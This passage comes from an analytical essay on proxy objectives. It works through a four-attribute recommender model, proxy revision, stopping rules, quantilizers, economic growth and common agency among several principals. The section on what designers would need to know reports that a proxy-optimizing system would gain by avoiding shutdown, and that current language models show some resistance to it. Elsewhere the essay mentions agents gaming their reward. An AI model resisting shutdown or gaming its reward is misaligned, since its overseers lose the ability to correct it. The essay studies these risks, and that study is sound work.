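This does not help against an optimizer that wastes resources. From (1, 1, 7, 7), such an optimizer could remove all the diversity while raising revenue by only 0.01, which would raise the proxy but lower true utility from 16 to 9.01. The model puts no limit on the optimizer's speed, so this could happen before the designers next check, however soon that is. By Proposition 3, the best result they can guarantee is therefore no gain, which they get by switching the optimizer off immediately.

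Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then assume that the optimizer is *efficient*, so it never changes an attribute more than it has to for a given proxy value. For example, it lowers diversity only to free up budget for revenue or quality. With an efficient optimizer, the designers can do better by choosing the proxy attributes with the highest sensitivity, where a little more of the budget would add the most true utility. By Theorem 3, if the proxy includes these attributes and no others, any increase in the proxy close to the current state also increases true utility.

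In the proof, an efficient optimizer uses all the budget it frees, moving it from attributes where a unit is worth less to attributes where a unit is worth more. The gain is roughly the budget moved times the difference in sensitivity. The error in this estimate grows with the square of the distance moved, so the gain is larger than the error for small enough moves.

At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and quality are the most sensitive attributes (0.5 each, against about 0.07 for each of the other two), so the designers are right to name them in the proxy. If the optimizer takes budget equally from the other two, that choice stays right until (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal and the designers should switch the optimizer off.

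The designers may have to stop earlier on another route. If the optimizer takes budget only from diversity, it reaches (4.12, 4.12, 4.12, 7), where true utility is 19.37. Well-being still has more of the budget than it should, but three attributes now tie for the highest sensitivity. If the proxy can include only two attributes, it must omit one of these three, and the optimizer could then take budget from that one.

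Proposition 4 extends the local guarantee to a whole sequence of revisions, provided the optimizer doesn't move too far between looks. Suppose revenue and quality each rise by 2 between looks. The designers see true utilities of 16, 18.81 and 20, and then stop. If revenue and quality each rise by 3 instead, true utility goes from 16 to 19.66 and back to 16, at (7, 7, 1, 1). The designers now name diversity and well-being, which have become the most sensitive, and two looks later the system is back at its starting point, (1, 1, 7, 7). The designers choose the right attributes every time, but the system cycles forever and is never at the first-best when they look.

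### Combining the two remedies

Proposition 5 guarantees the first-best when, in each round, the designers name only the most and least sensitive attributes and the optimizer keeps all the others fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), they could name revenue and diversity, which together have 50 units of budget. The optimizer splits this equally and reaches (5, 1, 5, 7), where true utility is 18. Quality is now the most sensitive attribute and well-being the least, so the designers name those two, and the second round ends at (5, 5, 5, 5).

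In general, true utility can keep rising as long as two attributes have different sensitivities, so the process can settle only where the budget is fully used and all sensitivities are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that true utility is concave (extra units never become more valuable) and that cost is convex (extra units never become cheaper), which makes any such state optimal.

| Remedy | True utility from (1, 1, 7, 7) | True utility from (1, 1, 5, 5) |
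|---|---|---|
| None | 14.14 | 14.14 |
| Fixed omitted attributes | 16 | 20 |
| Revised proxy, efficient optimizer, frequent looks | 19.37 to 20 | 20 |
| Both | 20 | 20 |

### What the designers would have to know

These results require an optimizer that moves slowly compared with how fast people react and that accepts new instructions. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the optimizer's proxy is 10 and could still reach 14.14, so a system that optimized only this proxy would do better by avoiding the switch. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their solution depends on keeping the system from interfering with such revisions. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks it is arguably easier to get a system to accept shutdown than to build the best proxy for every state.

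The designers must also know the sensitivity of every attribute. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and true utility, and that people use proxies because they can't do that. In the second round of the example, the designers have to reward community well-being, the attribute they left out because it was hard to measure. Neth also doubts that an optimizer can keep attributes fixed if nobody can measure them.

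To choose the attributes, the designers only have to judge where a little more of the budget would do the most good and where it would do the least. But they can't judge this for an attribute they have never thought of. Neth notes that requiring the system to do well on several proxies at once has the same limitation.

His other objection is that the results rely on compactness, which rules out any true utility with a lower limit. This matters less here because replacing the sum in the example with an S-shaped function of the sum multiplies all the sensitivities in a given state by the same number. The designers would still name the same attributes in each round and reach the same final state.

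### Stopping when things get worse

Neth also suggests a less demanding rule, which he calls chill optimization. The designers build the best proxy they can, let the optimizer run until true utility starts to fall, then stop it and try to build a better proxy. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. However, the rule may not lead to the first-best outcome, and if true utility falls from the start, they gain nothing.

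Even this much knowledge may arrive too late. Suppose revenue and quality in the four-attribute example each rise by 1 a month, with budget taken equally from the other two attributes. True utility peaks at 20 after four months and falls to 19.48 after five. Designers who see the drop immediately will stop then. If the drop takes a month to become visible, they stop at (7, 7, 1, 1), and the whole gain is gone. If it takes two months, the optimizer has already finished.

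The cause of a decline in true utility can also be unclear. Neth points out that a natural disaster or a hostile party might reduce it while the proxy is still helping, so stopping would be a mistake. Good luck elsewhere could similarly hide a proxy's failure. In public policy, there may also be legal or institutional reasons to continue with a failing proxy.

If the designers do see a peak, they may be able to rule out a second one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad family of ways to increase the pressure toward a proxy, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, so if it rises and then starts to fall, it won't rise again. The result doesn't cover the black-box optimizer of the attribute model, which can make true utility fall and recover repeatedly on its way to the maximum.

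The value of stopping also depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* illustrates this with a small numerical model. One proxy in the model overrates poor outputs that are rare at first. As optimization increases, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and later falls to 0.40, so stopping at the peak more than doubles the initial reward. Another proxy overrates an output that is already common, and true reward falls from the start.

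Developers can use a separate test as a stand-in for true utility. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes a scheduler that stops training a language model on a learned reward when the model's results on a downstream evaluation decline. In simulations, these results were a better stopping signal than the learned reward or the training loss. The method works only if the evaluation covers whatever is getting worse. For example, a test that left out community well-being would not detect its collapse.

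*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule for designers who can't observe true reward but can put an upper limit on the angle between it and the proxy. In the four-attribute example, the proxy's weights, (1, 1, 0, 0), are 45 degrees from the true weights. Designers who knew only that the angle was at most 45 degrees would stop when the even-handed path reached (5, 5, 5, 5), because they could be sure true utility was rising only until then. With a limit of 60 degrees, they would stop at a true utility of 19.32, and with a limit of 80 degrees at 16.38, barely above the start. A looser limit is safe but gives up more of the gain, and setting any limit requires some idea of how much the omitted attributes matter.

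Stopping early doesn't always help. Karwowski and colleagues tested pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. When further optimization would have kept improving true reward, stopping early only gives up some of the gain. The researchers generated the rewards at random, so the figure doesn't show how often proxies that omit attributes fail.

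A trial with weak optimization may also give no warning. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes failures in which a system's own optimization works against its designers. These failures appear only once the optimization is powerful enough.

### Optimizing less hard

Designers can also limit how strongly the system optimizes. Scaling down the reward has no effect on such a system, so the limit has to apply to the search itself.

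One such limit comes from Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, her *quantilizer* starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top few percent instead of the very best. Its expected harm is at most 10 times that of drawing from the ordinary distribution if it uses the top 10%, and at most 100 times if it uses the top 1%.

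The limit holds because no action can become more than 10 times as likely when the system chooses among the top tenth. If people would do something ruinous once in 10,000 decisions, this quantilizer would do it at most once in 1,000, even if nobody knows in advance which action is ruinous. A full optimizer would do it every time if it scored highest.

The protection depends on the distribution being safe, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. Suppose, in the four-attribute example, that the distribution is spread evenly over all the ways to use the whole budget. The full optimizer's true utility is 14.14. Choosing at random from the tenth of states with the highest proxy gives about 16.7 on average, and choosing at random from all of them gives about 17.0. The quantilizer avoids most of the harm here, but it does slightly worse than ignoring the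 proxy.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that quantilizing has the best guarantee if the demonstrations are good enough and the proxy can only overstate how well the system does. If the proxy can also understate it, pure imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee. In three simulated tasks, with a car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, the quantilizers did better than a full optimizer. One of them, using the top 1%, clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

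According to MIRI, quantilizers also do badly over repeated decisions. If each choice can make a harmful action 10 times as likely, a harmful sequence of three choices can become 1,000 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by assuming that costs are independent.

Cross and colleagues favor designs like quantilizers over relying on training alone, partly because a quantilizer might be easier to redirect when people find an error in its goal. Researchers at Google DeepMind are more skeptical, arguing in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that making a system optimize less strongly would limit its planning in general, at a "significant performance cost". They see more promise in shortening the period over which a system plans, and cite an experiment in which this prevented language-model agents from gaming their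 reward over several steps.

A short horizon does not protect an omitted attribute that the system can trade away in a single step, as a recommender can with diversity. It can also remove a protection. For example, a seller who considers only this quarter's sales has less reason to keep customers' trust.

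## Economic growth and a larger feasible set

The four-attribute example uses a fixed budget of 100, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also hold the feasible set fixed. But AI systems that are good at optimizing may find ways to produce things with fewer resources, which would enlarge the feasible set, perhaps enormously. People might prefer a rich world optimized for a partial objective to a poor world optimized for the right one.

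Let the budget in the four-attribute example be R instead of 100. An optimizer of revenue and engagement quality spends half of R on each, so both end at √(R/2) and true utility is √(2R). At a budget of 100, true utility is 14.14. At 128 it is 16, the same as the designers had at (1, 1, 7, 7). At 200 it is 20, the highest utility possible with the original budget, and at 1,000 it is 44.7. Designers should therefore prefer ten times the budget to the original budget spent perfectly, even if the objective still omits two of the four attributes.

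This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, whose proof holds for a budget of any size. Diversity and well-being are at zero whether the budget is 100 or a billion. Growth alone never raises an attribute that the proxy omits completely. It can only compensate by increasing the other attributes.

The loss compared with what the same growth could have achieved also gets larger. The first-best at budget R is 2√R, and optimizing the partial objective always reaches 71% of it, so the gap widens from 5.86 at a budget of 100 to 18.5 at 1,000. Whether growth "makes up the loss" therefore depends on whether the richer world is compared with the past or with the first-best at the new budget. The argument for growth relies on the first comparison. Most of this section does too, because that comparison is more favorable to growth.

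An objective that the optimizer can fully satisfy is a special case. Suppose the designers cap the rewards for revenue and quality at 6 each. Reaching both caps takes 72 units of budget, and keeping diversity and well-being at 7 takes another 98. With a budget of 170 or more, the optimizer can maximize its proxy without reducing either omitted attribute, so it no longer has a reason to reduce them, though it still might.

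### When the floors fall too

Growth may also make worse states possible. A recommender that predicts its users very accurately could probably damage a community more than a crude one could. If so, the floors fall as the budget rises, and the outcome depends on which changes faster.

Neth's example with happiness and beauty shows how much growth it can take to make up for the loss of an omitted attribute. Its resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and its first-best is worth 6.64. If beauty can't fall below zero, an optimizer of happiness alone can regain that value when the limit rises to 101. The limit has to rise to 3,200 if beauty can fall to −5, and to 102,400 if it can fall to −10. Each further unit that beauty can fall has to be offset by another unit of happiness, which takes about twice the resources.

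Theorem 2 has the same implication for any world that meets its compactness condition, however large the budget.

### How easily one attribute replaces another

The plain sum favors the growth argument because a unit of revenue can replace a unit of diversity no matter how scarce diversity is. If true utility is instead the sum of ln(1 + sᵢ) over the four attributes, each further unit of an attribute is worth less than the last. The balanced state (5, 5, 5, 5) is worth 4 ln 6, or 7.17. To match it with the other two attributes at zero, revenue and quality must each reach 35, because (1 + 35)² = 6⁴, and this takes a budget of 2,450. If the proxy covered revenue alone, the required budget would be about 1.7 million.

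If every attribute is essential, as in the product-based function, no budget is enough, because utility stays at zero.

Economists describe cases like these with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how readily people replace one thing with another. If σ is 2 and revenue becomes 1% cheaper relative to diversity, people would choose a mix with about 2% more revenue per unit of diversity. The elasticity is the same between all pairs of attributes and at all levels if utility has the form

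U = 4 × [¼(s₁^ρ + s₂^ρ + s₃^ρ + s₄^ρ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The factor of 4 keeps the value of the balanced state at 20. As σ grows, ρ approaches 1 and the formula approaches the plain sum. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the product-based function.

If σ is above 1, utility with two attributes at zero and the other two at s is 4s × 2^(−1/ρ). It reaches 20 when the budget is 50 × 4^(σ/(σ−1)).

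| Elasticity of substitution | Budget at which the partial objective regains a utility of 20 |
|---|---|
| Unlimited (plain sum) | 200 |
| 2 | 800 |
| 1.5 | 3,200 |
| 1.25 | 51,200 |
| 1.1 | About 210 million |
| 1 or less | None |

With floors at zero, growth can make up the loss only if the elasticity of substitution is above one. As the elasticity falls toward one, the growth required becomes implausible well before the elasticity reaches one.

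Positive floors weaken the condition slightly. If diversity and well-being can't fall below 1 and the elasticity is exactly one, a budget of 1,252 restores a utility of 20. The logarithmic example is similar, since adding 1 to each attribute works like guaranteeing one unit of it. With an elasticity of ½, however, utility can never exceed eight times the floor, so no budget restores 20 unless the floors are above 2.5.

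Real attributes differ in their elasticity of substitution. Most people would probably accept duller videos in exchange for enough money, but not a collapse in safety. One omitted attribute of the second kind is enough to defeat the growth argument, even if money can replace all the others. The argument is therefore more convincing for a particular omitted attribute than as a general reassurance.

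### Growth that favors what is measured

When the budget grows, an agent that keeps some weight on the omitted attributes increases them too. In Wang and Huang's model, with the alignment gap λ at 0.5, an agent with a budget of 100 ends at (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16). Doubling the budget moves it to (8.94, 8.94, 4.47, 4.47) and raises true utility from 18.97 to 26.83.

That result assumes that growth helps all four attributes equally. Suppose instead that technology reduces the budget needed for revenue and quality only, from s² to s²/4 each. The agent now ends at (13.72, 13.72, 1.71, 1.71). The plain sum rises to 30.9, but diversity and well-being fall by almost half. A unit of budget now produces more of the measured attributes, so the agent moves resources toward them.

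The fall in diversity does not by itself show that the objective is bad, because if attributes are perfect substitutes, people would also choose less diversity once revenue became easier to produce. The next table compares what people would want with what the agent gives them. In every row, the agent gives the omitted attributes a fixed weight of one half per unit.

| Elasticity of substitution | Best level of diversity, before and after | Utility under the agent, before | Utility under the agent, after |
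|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (plain sum) | 5 → 3.16 | 18.97 | 30.87 |
| 1 | 5 → 5 | 17.89 | 19.40 |
| ½ | 5 → 5.54 | 16.87 | 12.20 |

When the elasticity is below one, people would use part of the gain in revenue to have more diversity, but the agent provides less. Growth then lowers true utility, even though the agent still gives some weight to everything people value. If the cost of revenue and quality fell to a hundredth of the original, utility in the bottom row would drop to 2.8. An agent whose residual weight rose as diversity became scarce would do better, but Wang and Huang's basic model gives each attribute a constant weight.

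The economist William Baumol described a similar imbalance in the 1960s. Productivity rises quickly in industries such as manufacturing and slowly in work such as live music or teaching. A string quartet still needs four players for the length of the piece. Musicians' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to cars. A society that makes more cars with the same effort can still afford as many concerts as before, or more, but it has to spend a growing share of its income on them.

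Baumol's concerts survive if the people who want them decide how to spend the money. In the attribute model, that decision belongs to an optimizer that gives concerts half their proper weight or none. It therefore has a reason to cut back on concerts as their relative cost rises, even if a willing audience would pay that cost.

AI could plausibly bring this kind of growth. Developers improve systems by training them against a measure of success, so progress may come fastest where results are easy to score. But AI may also make neglected attributes cheaper to provide, for example by helping moderators care for a community. If the prices of diversity and well-being fell by the same factor of four, instead of those of revenue and quality, the agent would end at (5, 5, 10, 10), which is worth 30 by the plain sum. If the agent placed no residual weight on the neglected attributes, the same technology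 would achieve nothing, because the agent would not buy diversity at any price.

Wang and Huang's conjecture that a more capable agent could leave people worse off also applies here, because their model represents an agent's capability by its budget. They reason that production has diminishing returns, so an agent with abundant resources gains little from more work and may gain more by making its output harder to evaluate. They assume that evaluation does not improve as agents become more capable.

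### What happened to pollution as countries got richer

Environmental economists have debated a real version of the growth challenge for decades. People value clean air, but a firm's profits mostly don't reflect it. *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* (Stern, 2015) traces the debate to a 1991 study by Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger. Critics of a North American trade agreement had warned that growth would damage Mexico's environment. Grossman and Krueger compared air pollution in cities around the world and found that several pollutants peaked at about Mexico's income level at the time. Pollution seemed to rise with income at first and then fall, a pattern economists call the environmental Kuznets curve.

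Wilfred Beckerman drew the strongest conclusion in 1992, writing that becoming rich was "the best – and probably the only – way" for most countries to attain a decent environment. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues replied in 1995 that this assumes environmental damage during growth is not irreversible enough to reduce later income or severe enough to stop growth. Torras and Boyce (1998) objected to treating environmental harm as a temporary problem that growth will solve, and compared this view to the claim that the benefits of growth trickle down to the poor.

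The pattern was sensitive to corrections in the data. Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson (2002), in *Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve*, repeated Grossman and Krueger's later analysis with a cleaned and extended version of the original data. In the old data, sulfur dioxide peaked at an income of about $4,000 per person. In the corrected data for the same cities and years, it fell until income reached about $7,000, rose until about $14,000, then fell again. Smoke still peaked at about $6,000, and total airborne particles fell steadily with income in both versions. Harbaugh and colleagues concluded that the data gave little support for pollution rising and then falling with income.

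The relationship between income and pollution also depends on how pollution is measured. Stern separates concentrations, the amount of a pollutant in the air where people live, from total emissions. Concentrations in cities can fall because industry spreads out, even while national emissions rise. In Stern's results, concentrations of fine particles stop rising near the average national income, though that estimate is imprecise. Emissions of carbon dioxide and sulfur keep rising with income if other factors stay the same. A 1% increase in income goes with a roughly 0.85% to 0.9% increase in emissions from industrial activity.

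Studies still disagree about whether carbon emissions follow the curve. *Economic growth and environmental quality*, a meta-analysis of 588 results from earlier studies, finds no support for the curve in greenhouse gases. *Beyond Income* (2026) finds one for carbon dioxide, using data from 128 countries between 1990 and 2022, but describes it as conditional and gives energy use a central role. An apparent curve can also be a statistical accident. Stern cites a simulation in which researchers generated unrelated trending series and found an apparent Kuznets curve in 40% of cases.

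### Who puts clean air into the objective

The theory behind the curve mostly concerns the first-best. In the typical model that Stern describes, one consumer values both goods and clean air, and polluters in effect pay for the damage they do. Even then, growth need not reduce pollution. Let σ now be the elasticity of substitution between pollution and other inputs in production, and let η measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Pollution rises with growth when

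1/σ > η

and falls when the inequality is reversed. With σ at 1 and η at 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra unit to a quarter, and people choose cleaner air. With η at ½, an extra unit keeps about 71% of its value, and they choose more pollution. If σ and η are both constant, pollution can't first rise and then fall.

Firms will not act on that preference without policy. Stokey (1998), in *Are There Limits to Growth?*, derives a curve of this shape and finds that long-run growth depends on whether the return on capital can stay constant as regulation keeps getting stricter. Stern criticizes the model's assumption that countries adopt no environmental policy until they reach a certain income, since poor countries do have such policies.

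The best evidence on the mechanism is Shapiro and Walker's (2018) *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?*, which reports that air pollution from US manufacturing fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008 while output rose substantially. The fall came mostly from factories making the same products with less pollution per unit. Shapiro and Walker estimate that regulation had the same effect as doubling a tax on pollution, and that it accounted for most of the fall, more than productivity or trade. The 2015 version of the paper put regulation's share at 75% or more.

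A pollution tax adds clean air to what a firm optimizes, so the American case shows a government changing the objective. It doesn't show that growth compensates people for an omitted attribute or improves that attribute by itself. Growth may still have helped. The World Bank argued in 1992 that richer people demand a better environment and have more resources to pay for one. In terms of the attribute model, growth can make the principal more willing to revise the proxy, but this protects the omitted attribute only if the principal is still able to revise the proxy.

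Emissions also depend on how fast the economy grows. Stern finds that emissions of sulfur and greenhouse gases would fall by about 1% to 1.5% a year in a typical country with no growth, as technology and policy improve. If emissions of a pollutant fall by 1.5% a year in this way and rise by 0.9% for each 1% of growth, they fall by 0.6% a year when the economy grows by 1% a year. If AI raised growth to 10% and nothing else changed, they would rise by 7.5% a year, and technology and policy would have to reduce them six times as fast to keep them level.

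## One AI system serving many principals

When the government made pollution expensive for American factories, it became a second principal alongside their owners. Many AI systems also have several principals. A chatbot may have to satisfy the developer that trained it, the business that deploys it, the people who use it and the regulators who can fine its operator. Economists call it *common agency* when several principals try to influence one agent.

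Having several principals could protect omitted attributes, because one principal may measure what another leaves out. But principals who act separately can undo each other's incentives, a problem economists studied first.

### When separate principals do as well as a united group

The general theory comes from *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986). Some principals choose to share an agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through the same broker. Others have power over the agent whether or not anyone chose the arrangement, as when state and federal governments tax the same firm. A commercial chatbot has both kinds of principal, since businesses choose to use it and regulators have the power to restrict it.

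In the model, the principals can't see what the agent does, but they all see the result. Each separately offers a payment that depends on the result, and the agent cares only about the total. Whatever the agent ends up doing, the principals get it to do that at the lowest possible total cost. If a cheaper combined offer would lead to the same action, any one principal could adjust its own offer to cancel out the others' and bring the total down to the cheaper one.

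The agent may still take the wrong action. Bernheim and Whinston show that principals acting separately generally do as well as a united group only if the united group could reach the first-best outcome without seeing the agent's effort. That is possible when the agent prefers the action that suits the principals as a group, doesn't care which action it takes, or doesn't mind risk. Otherwise even a united group would fall short of the first-best, and acting separately adds to the loss. When the agent chooses how hard to work, it typically works too little, because each of J principals weighs only a 1/J share of the gain from extra effort against the full cost of inducing it.

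The principals can avoid the extra loss by paying a risk-neutral intermediary who alone deals with the agent. This fails if the principals can also deal with the agent directly. A developer that controls a model's training could act as the intermediary, but only for the parties that pay it.

By these conditions an AI system is an easy case, since a system that considers only its reward doesn't mind risk and has no other preference among actions. But the outcome is efficient only for the principals who make offers. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997), in *Common Agency and Coordination*, show this limit in a model where lobbies offer a government money in return for policies. Unlike the hidden effort in the previous model, the policies are visible to everyone. The lobbies make *truthful* offers, which rise and fall with the policy by exactly as much as its value to them does. The result is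 then efficient for the lobbies and the government together, as Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, had shown for a narrower set of preferences. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to each party, however much it has, the government acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of everyone's gains. Lobbies that mind parting with money less get more weight.

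Suppose a platform can rank its content in one of two ways. The first ranking is worth 5 to an advertiser but does damage worth 4 to a community that can't bid. The second is worth 3 to a publisher. The advertiser can outbid the publisher, so the platform chooses the first ranking, although its total value is 1 and the second's is 3. The platform would choose the second if the community could also bid, or if the platform itself gave the community's loss more than half its proper weight. The weight it gives that loss is the residual weight discussed earlier. In Dixit and colleagues' model, the government's own concern for social welfare protects people who don't lobby in the same way.

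If the agent's effort is hidden, the outcome can be inefficient even for the principals. According to *Reform for Sale* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2023), the principals' offers then no longer reflect what they want, the only equilibrium is inefficient, and principals with similar aims free-ride on each other's payments.

### How incentives weaken as principals multiply

In 1996 Dixit combined common agency with several tasks, and found that principals who set linear pay separately give weaker incentives than they would together. In the one-task case, the agent chooses effort t at a cost of ½t², and n principals observe t plus an error with variance σ². A unit of effort is worth bᵢ to principal i and B to all the principals together. Principal i pays a fixed sum βᵢ plus αᵢ per unit of observed effort.

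The agent responds to the total rate, A = α₁ + … + αₙ, and chooses t = A. Its pay, net of effort and risk, is worth

(β₁ + … + βₙ) + ½A² − ½rσ²A²

where r is again the agent's risk aversion. Each principal sets its fixed sum just high enough to keep the agent, given what the others offer. Apart from a constant, principal i therefore receives

(bᵢ − αᵢ)A + ½A² − ½rσ²A²

Raising αᵢ slightly raises A by the same amount. The principal gains bᵢ − αᵢ from the extra effort and pays the agent rσ²A for the extra risk. (It also pays more for the effort the agent was already making, but it recovers that through a lower fixed sum.) At the best rate, gain and cost are equal, so

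αᵢ = bᵢ − rσ²A

Adding this up over all n principals gives A = B − n rσ²A, and hence

A = B / (1 + n rσ²)

Separate principals subtract the cost of risk n times, while a united group would subtract it once, because each principal pays for all the extra risk it causes and ignores how the extra effort benefits the others. The table uses B = 1 and rσ² = 0.5.

| Number of principals | Total pay rate | Joint surplus |
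|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.146 |

The formula also applies to principals who don't care about the task. A principal with bᵢ = 0 sets a rate of −rσ²A, which is a penalty for doing the work.

Suppose two professors share a research assistant, and each cares about a different one of two projects. *Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of university course notes, works through a similar case. With the same numbers, each professor pays 0.75 for a unit of progress on their own project, more than the 0.67 they would agree on together. Each also deducts 0.25 for a unit of progress on the other's project, so the assistant receives 0.50 for either. With ten professors and ten projects, each pays about 0.92 for their own project, and the other nine deduct a total of 0.75.

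The deduction works like insurance, because it makes the assistant's income depend less on luck in the other project. Each professor can therefore employ the assistant for less, at the expense of the other's project. The course notes explain the deduction as a way to reduce the assistant's effort, and so the fixed salary. That can't be the whole reason, because the deduction is proportional to rσ² and disappears if the assistant doesn't mind risk, however tiring the work is.

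If neither professor could see the other project's results or base pay on them, each would pay 0.67 for their own project and deduct nothing. According to the notes, information probably can't be separated this neatly in politics, where many of the examples come from.

For a system with no risk aversion, r is zero and the total rate is B, regardless of the number of principals. Dilution may still affect the company behind the system if its managers face several regulators and dislike uncertain penalties. But it gives no reason to expect the system itself to pursue its objective less strongly because more parties contribute to that objective.

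Money also matters to these results because a principal who offers more for an outcome must be willing to pay it, so the offers contain some information about what each outcome is worth to the principal. Someone who adds a term to a reward function, or a line to a model's instructions, can make it more emphatic without spending more.

### Several measures, one set of weights

The effect of several principals on an AI system depends mainly on how their measures combine. Suppose each principal in the four-attribute example contributes the sum of the attributes it measures, and the system maximizes the total. That total is a weighted sum of the attributes, so each attribute again ends up in proportion to its weight.

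| What the principals measure | Combined weights | Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: revenue and quality. The other: diversity and well-being | 1, 1, 1, 1 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| The same, but the first counts three times as much | 3, 3, 1, 1 | (6.71, 6.71, 2.24, 2.24) | 17.89 |
| One: revenue and quality. The other: revenue and diversity | 2, 1, 1, 0 | (8.16, 4.08, 4.08, 0) | 16.33 |
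| Ten principals, all revenue and quality | 10, 10, 0, 0 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 |

In the first row, neither principal's objective is complete. Optimizing either one alone would give 14.14, but together they reach the first-best. The ten principals in the last row do no better than one of them would, because they all omit the same attributes, and having more principals helps only where their omissions differ.

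Overlap causes a second loss. The two principals in the third row measure three attributes between them but reach only 16.33, because both count revenue. A single principal who measured all three once would reach 17.32. If every attribute is essential, the third row has no value, since well-being is at its floor.

Adding a principal can therefore make things worse. If a third party that measures revenue and quality joins the two principals in the first row, the weights become 2, 2, 1 and 1, and true utility falls from 20 to 18.97. A real recommender could easily end up with the same weights if the developer measures revenue and quality, the business measures revenue, the users ask for quality and diversity, and a regulator checks well-being. Without the regulator, well-being would drop to zero and true utility to 16.67. The regulator adds more than one might expect from a single measure because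 no other principal measures well-being.

In these figures, everyone's true utility is the plain sum. If the principals want different things, they have no such common standard. A business that cares only about revenue and quality gets 10 from the first-best in the first row and 14.14 from the last row, so the first-best would be almost a third worse for it.

That gives it a reason to push for a higher weight. If it counts three times as much as the other principal, its own total rises from 10 to 13.42. If the other principal then triples its weight too, both totals return to their original values, and either principal can gain by raising its weight again. Equal weights are therefore unlikely to last if the principals can choose their own.

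### Learning weights from people who may exaggerate

The same temptation arises when a system learns what people want by watching them. In an *assistance game*, a robot shares one person's goal but doesn't know it at first and has to infer it from the person's behavior. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends this to N people with different goals. Each person demonstrates some behavior, and the robot then acts to maximize a measure of social welfare. The paper uses the sum of everyone's payoffs, though the measure could also be the lowest individual payoff.

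With one person the game is cooperative, because the robot and the person want the same thing. With several people, each may do better by misleading the robot. Suppose two people each demonstrate a setting between 0 and 10, and the robot learns to match the average. The first wants 4 and demonstrates 4. The second wants 6 and can get it by demonstrating 8, which makes the average 6.

Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 to show that no design removes the problem completely. If nobody can ever gain by misleading the system, whatever their preferences, then the system must be a random mixture of rules that allow only two outcomes and rules that let one person choose. They also show that computational difficulty does not prevent this manipulation for a widely used family of learning methods, because the best misleading demonstration is easy to compute.

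A real example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from its users. In less than 24 hours, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks, partly by sending many messages and partly by sending very extreme ones. Extreme messages have the same effect as exaggerated demonstrations.

One proposed remedy is to learn from behavior that matters to the person for its own sake. Someone who tends their own garden in a way they dislike, only to influence a robot that will later tend everyone's, has to live with the result. For a single decision where payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to M, nobody gains by misleading the robot if they care more than M times as much about their own result as about the robot's. Weaker concern for their own result can still reduce the incentive to mislead. In a vote among three people on three options, a voter who cares only about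 the outcome has a reason to vote dishonestly under a third of their possible preferences. That share falls to a ninth if they care as much about their own choice as about the outcome. The remedy doesn't suit a chatbot whose users can rate answers without having to live by them.

In this model, the designers set equal weights by choosing the plain sum of payoffs, and the people can only try to distort the preferences that the weights apply to. Counting everyone equally also requires a common scale for their payoffs, which the robot needs some way to obtain.

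### Who sets the weights

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) applies common agency to steering a language model while it is answering, without retraining it. Several principals, each with its own objective, offer the model incentives. The paper proves that the game has only one equilibrium policy, so the outcome of their competition is predictable. The weights are set before the game starts, and the principals can't change them during play.

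*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) models alignment as a social planner's decision. If people's utilities are linear in a fixed list of features, choosing how to align a system means maximizing a linear function over a convex set, much like the weighted sums above. The planner can maximize total welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose, and the paper shows how to turn such limits into a training procedure. In the second row of the table, keeping diversity and well-being at 3 or above would raise true utility from 17.89 to 18.81. The planner can protect only the listed features, as is also true of the designers who freeze attributes or revise a proxy.

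*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies the reverse case, in which one user consults several AI systems whose providers have their own goals. The paper assumes that some weighted mix of the systems' goals comes within an error ε of the user's, but nobody has to choose that mix. This assumption makes precise the condition that omissions must differ. If every provider left out community well-being, no mix could include it. In the four-attribute example, where well-being can range from 0 to 10, ε would then be at least 5, a quarter of the first-best.

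Deployed systems often rank their principals instead of weighting them. OpenAI's Model Spec, a published set of rules for how its models should behave, has a "chain of command". According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a model obeys the platform (OpenAI) first, then the developer who builds on the platform, then the user.

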